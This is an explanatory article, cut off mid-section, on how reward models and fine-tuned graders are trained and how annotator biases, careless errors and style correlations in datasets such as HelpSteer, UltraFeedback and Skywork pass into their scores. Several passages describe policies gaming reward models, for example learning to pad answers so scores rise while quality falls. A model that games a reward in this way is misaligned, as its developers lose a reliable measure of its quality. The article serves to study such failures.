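# Reward models and fine-tuned graders: how they inherit the biases of their annotators

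## What reward models and fine-tuned graders are

A reward model is a language model trained to score text. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, and a higher number is supposed to mean a better response. Developers use the number to train another language model or to pick among that model's outputs. Reward models are one kind of grader. A grader is any language model fine-tuned to judge text, whether it outputs a score, a class or a written verdict. To fine-tune is to take an existing model, the base model, and continue its training on a smaller set of examples made for one job. Researchers also fine-tune graders to mark exam answers, compare chatbots or check summaries against their sources.

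Graders learn from examples that an annotator, either a person or another model, has already judged. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) states that graders fine-tuned on human evaluations "inevitably inherit the biases and inconsistencies" of the annotators. How much they inherit has to be measured, and it depends on how developers build the graders and what data they train them on.

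### Why train one model to judge another

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows side by side two chatbots' responses to a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. A program can check an answer to "Who is the president of the United States?" against a fact, but nobody can write one that checks which poem is better. Most of what people want from a chatbot, such as tone, tact and the right amount of detail, is more like the quality of a poem than the correctness of a factual answer.

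Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. But training may require judgements on thousands or millions of batches of responses, and Lambert says a fairly small contract for human comparisons costs around $500,000 and takes about six weeks. So developers buy a limited number of judgements, train a grader to predict them, and use it to judge everything else.

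The grader then has two uses. The first is to supply reward during training. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, because optimizing for the score alone tends to produce responses that exploit the reward model's flaws. The second use, best-of-n, avoids the expense of training by leaving the policy unchanged. The policy writes n responses to one prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. If four drafts score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common pattern in which quality first rises with n and then falls, because a larger pool also contains more responses that score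 well for bad reasons.

The other use is measurement. To compare two chatbots, a researcher collects their answers to the same prompts, has a grader pick the better answer each time, and reports the win rate. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that this kind of evaluation is the same task as reward modelling, and that the two research communities rarely cite each other, with citations between the fields making up less than 10% of the total.

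Even on the same task, a fault in a grader does different damage in measurement than in training. If a grader scores long answers too highly, using it for measurement ranks a wordy chatbot too high but leaves the chatbot unchanged. In training, the policy gets more reward for padding, so it learns to pad, and its scores rise while its answers get worse. Gehrmann invokes Goodhart's law here, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

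### A score, a class or a written verdict

The commonest grader puts out a single score, and developers train it on preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. To build it, they take a language model and attach a small extra layer, the "head", which turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into one number. No annotator ever supplied such a number. Annotators only picked winners, so training needs a formula that connects scores to picks. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

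P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where σ, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the grader scores response A at 1.2 and response B at 0.4. The difference of 0.8 implies that an annotator would pick A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 69%. If the annotator did pick A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator picked B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and the correction to the grader's weights is larger. Training repeats this over the whole set, adjusting the scores until the differences between them fit the annotators' choices as closely as they can.

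Only the difference between the two scores matters. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same 0.69, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. The formula also makes assumptions about the people behind the labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four and notes that they are often violated in practice: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference in that number affects the choice, and the comparisons are independent, with no effect of who the annotator was. The last assumption is especially important here because the formula has no term for the annotator, so the annotators' peculiarities end up in the score.

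"Implicit" reward models do without the head. They score a response by how much more probable it is under the trained model than under the model that training started from. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares them with ordinary reward models. Both kinds can use the same pairs and the same Bradley–Terry loss.

Classifiers work from single answers, each with its own label. For a mathematics problem the label might be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and training pushes the grader's stated probability of correctness towards it. The output now has a meaning without a rival to compare it with: 0.9 is a claim that this answer is probably right. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, trained a grader of this sort for both measurement and reward. It reads a question, a reference answer and a model's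 response, and assigns one of three classes: correct, incorrect or invalid, the last for things like a response that breaks off halfway. The training data make the classifier, and the subject matter does not. Lambert notes that a grader trained on *pairs* of one right and one wrong solution is still a Bradley–Terry model, although the literature has often muddled the two. (There are also graders that score each step of a solution separately, which need a label for every step.)

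Other graders take a question and two responses and write a critique followed by a verdict, "A" or "B". Training them is less direct because a label records which response won but not why. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) describes the usual methods. In some, a stronger "teacher" model writes many critiques with verdicts, the developer sorts them by whether the verdict matches the label, and the grader learns to imitate the matching ones or to prefer them to the others. In another, the grader writes its own critiques without a teacher, and reinforcement learning rewards it when its verdict matches the label. *EnGRICH* (2026) adds human critiques for a small fraction of the examples and leaves the rest with only preference labels. A grader that learns from a teacher's critiques inherits the teacher's way of arguing as well as the annotators' preferences.

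All of these differ from a prompted judge, which is a general language model that gets instructions but no fine-tuning for the task. The best-known instructions, from the chatbot test MT-Bench, tell the model to compare two answers on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to ignore their order and length. A prompted judge has no task-specific labels to inherit biases from, but it may have the same weaknesses because its developers already trained it on human and model preferences. In the literature, "LLM-as-a-judge" and "generative reward model" can each mean a prompted judge or a fine-tuned one.

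Whether a fine-tuned grader works better than a prompted judge seems to depend on how closely the fine-tuning data match the job. Gehrmann tested how well prompted judges could tell whether a summary is faithful to its source article. The best judge reached a correlation of 0.50 with human ratings, compared with 0.59 for an older grader fine-tuned on the same kind of ratings. Other researchers have found the reverse in similar set-ups. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuned judges did well in particular settings but could not generally replace a stronger model.

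### Who wrote the response, and who judged it

Every training example has a response source and a label source. The response source is whoever or whatever wrote the text, which may be a person, a model, or a person editing a model's draft. The label source is whoever or whatever judged the text to be good, bad or better than another. People often confuse the two, for example by calling a dataset "human" because humans labelled it, even though models wrote all the responses. PRISM, in which users judged replies from 21 models, is human in this sense. In UltraFeedback, an early and widely used synthetic preference dataset, models both wrote the responses and supplied the labels.

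| | A person labels | A model labels |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote it** | Readers vote on answers that strangers posted to a forum | A large model marks pupils' essays, and a small grader learns from the marks |
| **A model wrote it** | PRISM | UltraFeedback |
| **A person edited a model's draft** | An annotator repairs a draft and marks the repaired version as better | A model compares the repaired version with the draft |

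Real datasets often fit more than one column. For CompassVerifier, Liu and colleagues had other models judge model-written answers and discarded those on which small models already agreed. Answers that a stronger model judged consistently went into the training pool. People labelled the cases still in dispute, and most of the valuable ones went into the test set. Some labels involve no annotator. Lambert describes asking a model for a poem in which each sentence starts with the letter g, asking again without that condition, and recording the first poem as chosen without anyone comparing the two.

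The source of the labels determines which traits earn a reward, but only from among the traits in the responses, and some of those traits occur together. Liu, Shi and Sun give an example from PRISM of how hard such traits are to separate. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answers only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, who had replaced Zuma in 2018, and adds that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer, presumably because it was right, but it was also longer, more cautious, more polite and written in GPT-4's style. A grader that learned to reward any one of these traits would also prefer GPT-4's answer.

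More pairs help only if some of them separate correctness from courtesy, with right answers that are curt and wrong ones that are courteous. A training set's stylistic coverage is the range of styles among its responses and the extent to which style varies independently of quality. A set with thirty styles still has poor coverage if the good answers are all in the same three. Poor coverage is a practical concern. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on PRISM for *What do Reward Models Memorize?* and found that the strongest predictor of how the models handled a pair was which chatbot had written each response. The reward models never saw the chatbots' names, so they can only have picked this up from the text.

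### Error, bias and taste

Annotators disagree with one another, and with themselves, for reasons that call for different treatment.

Some of it is random error. Lambert reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT asked the user to choose between two answers that say nearly the same thing. A tired user might click the left one today and the right one tomorrow. Errors like that have no consistent direction, so they cancel out with enough labels. Statisticians account for them in the Bradley–Terry formula by multiplying the gap in scores by a number β for each annotator, which is large for a careful annotator and small for a careless one. With the gap of 0.8 from the worked example, an annotator with β = 1 picks the better response 69% of the time, while one with β = 0.25 picks it 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

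Annotator bias is a systematic tendency to reward a trait that the task did not ask anyone to reward. For example, an annotator told to choose the more accurate answer might skim and take length as a sign of thoroughness. Collecting more labels from this annotator only reinforces the pattern. No value of β describes this bias. The annotator usually picks the longer answer even when it is worse, but a positive β implies that they usually pick the better one. A negative β implies that they prefer the worse answer in every comparison, even when it is shorter.

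Annotators also disagree because their tastes differ. One reader prefers the goldfish poem with tidy rhymes and another prefers the looser one. Each would make the same choice next week, and neither is mistaken. Liu, Shi and Sun argue that for a dataset like PRISM such variation is something to study rather than a nuisance, and that the hard part is deciding whether a reward model should estimate the average preference, a subgroup's, or each person's own. Anyone who uses the ordinary formula makes that decision implicitly. A predicted probability of 0.69 could mean that every annotator leans slightly towards A, or that 69 people in a hundred firmly prefer A and 31 firmly prefer B. The gap in scores is 0.8 in both cases, and a policy trained on it will favour what the 69 prefer.

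Having the same person label the same pair twice can reveal random error, but the labels alone can't show whether a stable preference for long answers is a bias, a taste or a fair reflection of longer answers being better. Accuracy, the standard test of a grader, can't show this either. Razin and colleagues define it in the usual way, as the share of unseen pairs in which the grader scores the chosen response above the rejected one. If the same annotators labeled the unseen pairs, a grader that has learned their bias will get a higher accuracy than one that has not.

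Calling a preference a bias requires a standard from outside the labels. One such standard is the instructions given to annotators. If they asked for brevity, a preference for short answers is not a bias. For questions with a definite answer, researchers can use a reference answer, though Liu and colleagues found some wrong references while checking theirs for CompassVerifier, and they left out open-ended questions. For everything else, researchers mostly rely on more human judgement, collected under tighter conditions. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a popular training set and found that when only one of two responses used lists or similar structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. That could be a bias, or the structured answers could have been better. So they built counterfactual pairs, two versions of one response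 that are meant to differ in a single trait, and took the majority view of three people on each of 100 pairs per trait. Reward models trained on the set disagreed with that majority on only about 15% of the pairs that tested structure, but on more than half of those that tested needless jargon. By this standard, the models' handling of jargon is the clearer fault, since the human judges mostly shared their preference for structure. Someone who thinks readers in general are too easily impressed by bullet points would want a different standard.

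## Who writes and who labels the training examples

Developers who release a training set usually publish a paper that records who wrote the responses, who judged them and what instructions the judges followed. Readers can use it to check whether GPT-4 supplied every label, for example, or whether all the annotators lived in one country. But finding out whether a grader trained on GPT-4's labels shares GPT-4's preferences takes an experiment in which researchers change the labels and retrain the grader. The papers also contain mistakes, such as one for a popular mixture of datasets that attributes to people about 6,700 labels that came from GPT-4.

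### From 200 annotators to 7,000

The chipmaker NVIDIA has released three generations of a human-labelled dataset called HelpSteer. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes the first. An NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters wrote four responses to each of 10,459 prompts. About half of the prompts came from Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators, and the rest from templates. About 200 people in the United States labelled the responses, after an English test and a training course that ended with 35 practice ratings. They rated each response separately rather than comparing it with the others, scoring helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from 0 to 4, with a written definition for every level. After quality checks, 37,120 rated responses remained.

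Wang and colleagues had annotators give five separate ratings, including one for verbosity and one for helpfulness, because they worried that a grader trained only on which response is better would learn to reward length. The verbosity and helpfulness ratings still had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.85 for correctness and helpfulness. The 0.26 correlation does not by itself prove bias.

Because all the responses in this set come from one model, a grader can't learn from it to favour one chatbot's manner over another's, as Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models did with PRISM. But the grader is also trained on only the range of styles that one model produces.

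The responses in NVIDIA's next dataset came from a more varied mix of six models and some human writers, and people again labeled them. Wang, Dong and colleagues write in *HelpSteer2* that they released it because chatbots had improved, which makes older preference data less useful for training reward models. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) then added comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. After rating two responses, annotators chose one of six verdicts, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (3), and explained their choice. The scale had no zero for ties because the developers wanted annotators to look harder at small differences. An annotator who did not want to choose could only declare that neither response was valid.

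Three to five people judged each pair, but the grader trains on only some of their verdicts. For each pair, the developers kept the three verdicts closest together and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. A pair with verdicts of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, would be dropped because the closest three, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. This rule removed 10% of the pairs. The developers then dropped 22% of the remaining pairs because their average verdict rounded to zero, which left 7,118. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 in the raw verdicts to 0.878 after filtering.

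Part of that rise in agreement is automatic, because the filter deletes disagreements. It removes careless errors, but also pairs on which people's tastes differ. It does not remove a bias that the annotators share.

NVIDIA recruited far more widely for the third generation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 40,476 comparisons of responses from 17 models, made by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. The rating scale stayed the same, and three to five people judged each pair, but annotators of science questions now needed a relevant degree and annotators of code needed experience as software engineers. They could search the web but could not use language models.

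The instructions also changed, requiring annotators of code to consider whether it contained enough comments and annotators of other languages to penalize answers in the wrong language. A grader that learns from these pairs to prefer well-commented code has therefore learned the preference from the instructions rather than from an annotator bias, though the preference would look like a bias to someone who had only the labels.

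Scale AI managed the annotators for general questions, science and code, and Translated managed those for 13 languages other than English. Scale AI's annotators tended to give firm verdicts, with scores near 2 or −2, while scores from Translated's annotators clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have taught its annotators to be decisive, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Because each firm labelled different material, nobody can tell from the documentation which explanation is right.

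For licensing reasons, NVIDIA chose response models that allow commercial use and avoided ChatGPT's responses entirely. Many of the prompts came from people's conversations with ChatGPT, and in those NVIDIA had other models rewrite ChatGPT's earlier turns too.

### Editing a draft

People can also supply training responses by editing a model's draft. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected such edits on a large scale and split the work between reviewers and editors. The whole project involved more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries.

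Three to five reviewers each write two to ten sentences about a response, starting with a fixed phrase that grades it from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". The developers keep the three reviews whose grades agree best and pass them to an editor from a separate pool, who revises the response to address the criticisms and summarizes the changes. Responses that most reviewers called perfect or useless skip the editing stage, because they need either no changes or a full replacement. The release contains 14,461 responses with edits. To clean the data, the developers had Llama 3.3 70B compare each editor's summary with the reviews, and they dropped any review that the editor seemed to have ignored.

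The split is meant to stop editors from deciding for themselves what counts as an improvement. In the early batches, many ignored the reviews and changed whatever they thought needed changing. The developers sent these tasks back for a second edit and kept both versions as a preference pair, marking the edit that followed the reviews as preferred. On average, the rejected edits shortened responses by 122 characters, while the preferred ones lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues attribute this to effort, since deleting text is easier than writing it. The difference is small compared with the variation between edits, but it means that brevity is correlated with low effort in the pairs used for training.

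Edits are useful for training a grader because a draft and its edited version share most of their words, which makes it easier to tell what made the difference. Two models' answers to the same prompt may differ in every respect. But a grader trained on edits can also learn the editors' habits. In HelpSteer3, editors left the average length of general, scientific and multilingual answers within 100 characters of the original, while coding answers grew from about 2,244 characters to 3,026, probably because editors added comments and covered more cases. If a developer marked every edited coding answer as chosen and its draft as rejected, a reward model could predict many of the labels from length alone.

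To collect preference data on questions about images, Meta had annotators rate pairs of responses on a seven-point scale and let them correct the response they chose, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A developer who trusts such corrections can rank three responses from one comparison, with the edited version first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. That ranking assumes that the correction improved the response, which may not have been checked.

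### GPT-4 as the only annotator

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* without human labels because they wanted more data than they could afford to have people label. They collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and, for each one, drew four models at random from a pool of 17. To vary the models' behaviour further, they gave each model a short principle to follow, such as being honest. This produced 255,864 responses.

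GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Its prompt defined each score, required a reason for every score given, and showed all four responses together so that GPT-4 would judge them by the same standard. GPT-4 also wrote a critique of each response in a separate pass. The scores yield 340,025 preference pairs.

Cui and colleagues chose the pool to cover a range of styles. They included several sizes of the same model, such as Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The three write similarly but differ in ability, so the same style appears in better and worse answers. But GPT-4 has only one related model in the pool, GPT-3.5, and Google's Bard has none, so their styles probably appear less often in poor answers.

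GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback, which came from 17 models, including GPT-4 itself. Wang and colleagues, who argue for human labels, cite earlier findings that GPT-4 favors its own responses and those of models trained to respond like it. Showing GPT-4 four responses at once makes its scores more consistent, but would not remove a consistent bias toward its own style. Disagreement between human annotators sometimes reveals such a bias, but UltraFeedback has only one annotator.

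### What is inside Skywork 80K

Many developers now select preference pairs from published datasets instead of collecting their own. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) selected 81,973 pairs from about 378,000 in seven public datasets. The reward models they trained on these pairs ranked first and seventh on RewardBench, then the standard test. Four of the seven datasets belong to the Magpie family, in which models wrote both the prompts and the responses.

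| Part | Pairs | Who wrote the responses | Label source in the Skywork paper | Label source on closer inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | Six models and some people | People | People |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Eight models | People | GPT-4, and a rule |
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | Llama 3 and 3.1 models | ArmoRM, a reward model | ArmoRM |

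These counts are for version 0.1. RewardBench's maintainers noticed that around 5,000 of the Magpie prompts overlapped with their test questions. Version 0.2 omits those prompts and has about 77,000 pairs.

HelpSteer2 is the only part of the Skywork mixture with human labels, and it makes up about 9% of either version. The Skywork paper also describes WildGuardMix as labelled by people, which would raise the share to 17% of version 0.1. But Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), who built WildGuardMix, report in *WildGuard* that they asked models either to refuse a request or to comply with it, and had GPT-4 label the results for harm and refusal. People checked a sample of 500, and the majority of them agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of the labels for harmful prompts, 82% for harmful responses and 95% for refusals. Only the separate test set has human labels throughout, and the Skywork developers took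 their pairs from the training set.

GPT-4's labels for WildGuardMix don't record which of two responses was better. The Skywork developers decided that by rule, preferring the refusal if the prompt was harmful and the answer that complied if it was benign. They then kept only difficult, disguised prompts, and of those only the pairs that an earlier version of their reward model already got right, because adding the others had hurt its performance elsewhere.

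ArmoRM labelled the Magpie pairs by scoring five responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports that ArmoRM was itself trained on Preference 700K, where more than half of the labels came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A reward model trained on Skywork 80K therefore learns from GPT-4's judgements both directly, through OffsetBias and WildGuardMix, and indirectly, through ArmoRM.

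The developers' own opinions also affect the training data. ArmoRM often scored responses from the small Llama 3 8B above those from models with 70 billion parameters, which the developers considered a fault in ArmoRM. Before choosing pairs by average score, they subtracted 0.1 from the scores for the small model and 0.05 from those for Llama 3 70B, and they cut both sets down by hand. The mixture included only 42 pairs from the small model. The developers may well have been right that bigger models write better answers, but their belief affected which styles were in the grader's training data.

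### From 40 million pairs to 26 million

The same group's next dataset, SynPref-40M, starts from 40 million preference pairs drawn from more than 40 public sources. In over 99% of the pairs, a model wrote the prompt, the responses or both. The pairs already have labels, but their quality is very uneven, and the pipeline described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* selects which labels to trust.

In the first stage, a language model describes each pair: what kind of task it is, whether it has an objective answer, how controversial it is, what a good response needs, and how to judge this particular case. The pipeline then goes through these steps:

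1. **People label a small "gold" set.** They begin with pairs from Skywork 80K v0.2, correct the model's description where it is wrong, and decide which response is better.
2. **The developers train a reward model** on "silver" pairs, which have labels from language models, and test it on the gold pairs.
3. **They look for more pairs like the ones it gets wrong.** Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the human's choice. If p is 0.5 or less, the reward model has misjudged the gold pair, and the developers fetch eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. If p is higher, they fetch 8 × (1 − p), rounded up: four pairs at p = 0.6, but only one at p = 0.95.
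4. **Language models label the new pairs.** For each one, the developers look up similar gold pairs and put them in the prompt as worked examples. Several models vote, each more than once, with the two responses in random order. The result joins the silver set.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat, with people adding gold labels along the way. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

The second stage uses two consistency filters, and no people, to process the remaining tens of millions of pairs. One filter scores each pair with the best reward model from the first stage. If the response labeled "chosen" scores higher, the pair stays as it is. Otherwise, language models judge the pair with the help of gold examples. The other filter adds a reward model trained only on gold labels. A pair passes if its original label agrees with this model and with either the first reward model or the language models.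 The final set has 26 million pairs.

Consistency filtering is good at removing isolated mistakes, but much less suited to removing a bias shared by the original labels, the reward models and the language models, because they all agree on pairs that reflect it. Filtering can also remove too many difficult examples. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that when earlier versions of Llama 3 graded coding examples for training the chatbot, keeping only those with perfect marks removed a disproportionate number of hard problems. Performance fell until Meta's developers revised some of the hard examples to pass. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that not every pair they discarded was wrong, and that a detailed guideline for each pair may leave little room for minority preferences.

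Human labels are a tiny share of the result, although in the paper's ablations, they produced the largest gain in quality. Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the paper's authors, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total if the pace was steady. The paper gives only an upper limit of 500,000, which would still be under 2% of the 26 million.

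It is also debatable how human these labels are. The annotators could consult search engines and language models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. To judge code, they told a model to run it. For many questions with an objective answer, a model had marked each response correct or incorrect before the annotator read it. The rules forbade relying entirely on a model, and the annotator always made the final decision. Liu and colleagues therefore count all of this as human annotation, though NVIDIA's rules for HelpSteer3 would have forbidden it.

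The language models' help affected the labels. When people judged the gold pairs again without it, they matched the gold label on 81% of the objective pairs and 76% of the subjective ones. The models may have helped the original annotators avoid mistakes, or the annotators may have deferred to the models. The first explanation is easy to believe for objective questions, but it's harder to say what counts as a mistake on matters of taste, so a "human" label there may partly reflect a language model's preferences.

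### Private data

All of these sets are public, so outsiders can check them. Large developers also train on private data, and may disclose only how much they used. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta trained the reward model for Llama 2 on about 1.5 million public preference pairs and 1.4 million of its own, while InternLM2's developers trained their reward models on 2.4 million pairs from a mix of human and AI sources. Outsiders can't tell from these totals which labels came from people, or what instructions those people had.

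Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, despite having the strongest models. This is some indirect evidence that human annotators still matter, but job advertisements don't show how many labels the specialists supply, or whether they are allowed to use a model to help.

Meta discloses more about some of its methods. It trained versions of Llama 3 for code and for languages other than English, and used them when collecting human annotations in those areas, so the responses people judged there presumably came from different models than elsewhere. For long documents, Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 write most of the examples, because reading such documents is tedious for people. Those examples trained the chatbot, not a grader, but tedium is just as much of a problem when people compare two long answers.

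### The public sets compared

| Training set | Who wrote the responses | Who labelled them | Main instructions | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | One NVIDIA model | About 200 people in the US | Rate each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities | 37,120 responses |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Six models and some people | Three to five people per pair | Pick a winner and say by how much, with no ties | 7,118 pairs after filtering |
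| HelpSteer3-Preference | 17 models | Three to five people per pair, from over 6,400 in 77 countries and regions | As above, with extra rules for code and other languages, and no use of language models | 40,476 pairs, including some that averaged out to a tie |
| HelpSteer3 edits | Models wrote drafts and people edited them | Separate reviewers graded and criticized the drafts | Change what the reviewers criticized | 14,461 edited responses |
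| UltraFeedback | 17 models | GPT-4 | Score four responses together, from 1 to 5 on four qualities | 255,864 responses |
| Skywork 80K v0.2 | Almost entirely models, mostly Llama 3.1 | People for about 9%, GPT-4 and ArmoRM for the rest | Different for each part | About 77,000 pairs |
| SynPref-40M after filtering | Almost entirely models | People with access to language models for under 2%, and models or the original sources for the rest | In the first stage, follow a guideline that a model drafted for each pair | 26 million pairs |

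## How a bias in the labels becomes a bias in the scores

Suppose annotators lean slightly towards longer answers and a developer trains a reward model on their choices. The Bradley–Terry formula, turned around, shows what happens to the scores:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of annotators who pick A. If 70% pick A, the gap is 0.85, and if half do, it is 0. Anything that changes p in the labels changes the gap, whether annotators were careless, tired or fond of bullet points.

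### Careless errors and steady tilts

Suppose an annotator clicks the wrong button at a rate e, whichever response is better. A label then favours A if the annotator preferred A and clicked correctly, or preferred B and slipped:

p′ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

With an error rate of e = 0.1, a preference of 0.70 becomes 0.66, and the score gap falls from 0.85 to 0.66. A preference of 0.95 becomes 0.86, and the gap falls from 2.94 to 1.82. An even split stays even. These errors shrink every gap, especially large ones, but they never change which response scores higher as long as e is below one half. Their main cost is money, since at this error rate a developer needs about 56% more labels to detect a slight preference with the same confidence.

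Suppose that, given pairs of equally good answers, one long and one short, people consistently pick the long one 53% of the time instead of 50%. The score gap that matches this rate is ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12 in favour of the long answer. A grader computes its scores from features that all texts share, rather than storing a separate score for each response, so the simplest way for it to fit the 53% is to add about 0.12 to the score of long answers in general, including those nobody labelled.

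The tilt hardly matters for most pairs. A long answer that should win 70% of the time gets 72%. But the tilt does harm in close pairs, because it reverses the order whenever the long answer is worse by less than 0.12. For example, a long answer that should win 48% of the time gets 51% and ranks first.

Collecting more labels does not remove a bias. Suppose annotators comparing equally good answers favor one kind 53% of the time instead of 50%. With 100 labels, the standard error of that share is about five percentage points, so the three-point bias can't be distinguished from chance. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is half a point, and the grader learns the bias quite precisely.

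The constant 0.12 is a simplification. Annotators would produce the same 53% if they left 6% of pairs unread and clicked the longer answer. But that habit adds 0.19 to the gap when the long answer would win only 30% of the time if read, and 0.09 when it would win 70%, so it helps bad long answers more than good ones. A grader with a single weight for length will learn some average of these effects.

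### Annotators under the same pressure

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies similar reasoning to annotators' state while they work (their mood, attention and level of strain). In this account, each state has its own preference probability, and the reward model fits the average over all the states in the data.

Whether that does harm depends on whether the annotators' states shift the labels in one direction. Suppose an annotator's state raises the gap by 1 half the time and lowers it by 1 the other half. A preference of 0.70 then averages 0.66, just as it did with careless clicks. Now suppose a third of the labels come from strained annotators, who favour responses that offer quick emotional validation, and this adds 0.4 to the gap. If two responses are equally good but only one offers that validation, the average preference for it is 0.53,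 so the labels again tilt steadily in one direction.

The second case can occur whenever a state is common among annotators for long enough, even if they don't coordinate. If annotators also have the same deadlines or work with the same distressing material, their errors are correlated, and extra labels add less than they seem to. Five labels whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones. Agreement checks wouldn't catch this, just as they wouldn't catch any other bias that annotators share.

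Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis to test and have not measured such a shift. They note that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from moderating harmful content, with much less from comparing chatbots' answers. The averaging argument is sound, but whether it describes any real dataset is unknown.

### When style and quality always move together

A grader can also learn to reward style when no annotator cares about it. Suppose that in every training pair the better response is also the more polished one, by the same amount d. If the grader gives quality a weight of a and polish a weight of b, the gap is

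a·d + b·d = (a + b)·d

The labels can settle the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it. Here are three scoring rules that fit the training pairs equally well:

| Weights | Training pair: the better response is 1 unit more polished | New pair: the better response is 1 unit less polished |
|---|---|---|
| Quality 1, polish 0 | Better response leads by 1 | Better response leads by 1 |
| Quality 0.5, polish 0.5 | Better response leads by 1 | Tie |
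| Quality 0, polish 1 | Better response leads by 1 | Better response trails by 1 |

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem with preference data. Many reward functions fit the same comparisons, no matter how many there are, and a spurious feature can look exactly like a relevant one.

The labels don't determine how the weight is split between the two traits. If training starts from zero weights and follows the gradient, each weight grows in proportion to how strongly the base model represents that trait internally. Two traits represented equally strongly get a weight of 0.5 each. If polish is represented three times as strongly as the other trait, it gets three times the weight and accounts for nine tenths of the gap in scores.

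*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) includes a small simulation with three quality features and one spurious feature. The spurious feature changes only together with one of the quality features. That quality feature's true weight is 0.1 and the spurious feature's is zero, but the data determine only the sum of the two weights. The trained reward model therefore gives the spurious feature some weight, and more data of the same kind doesn't remove it.

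A realistic case is a developer who pairs draft coding answers with edited versions and always marks the edited version as chosen. The editors fixed bugs, but they also added comments and a closing line that explains the code. A grader trained on these pairs could learn to reward working code, comments, or closing lines. Each rule gets every training pair right, along with every held-out pair from the same source, so a test accuracy of 100% wouldn't show which rule the grader learned. But a grader that learned to reward comments would prefer broken code with comments to working code without them, while one that learned to reward working code would not.

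Unanimous labels also make the grader overconfident. When the edited version always wins, the loss for a pair falls from 0.13 at a score gap of 2 to 0.02 at a gap of 4, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. Training therefore keeps raising the weight of anything that distinguishes an edit from a draft until the developer stops it.

The remedy is again to include pairs in which the edited response isn't the better one. Some edits make a response worse, and a developer could have people find them and mark the draft as chosen. NVIDIA's pairs of two edits of the same draft also help, because both responses were edited and a grader can't use that to pick the winner, although the winners in those pairs tended to be longer. If only 2% of 10,000 pairs separate comments from correctness, a grader has only 200 pairs from which to learn the difference.

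### How a spurious feature gets a weight

Style and quality are usually only partly correlated, and Moya and colleagues work out what happens in that case. Their main subject is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but an ordinary reward model is a special case of their equations. They describe each response by a list of features. Causal features determine how good the response is, and spurious ones don't. The score is a weighted sum of all the features.

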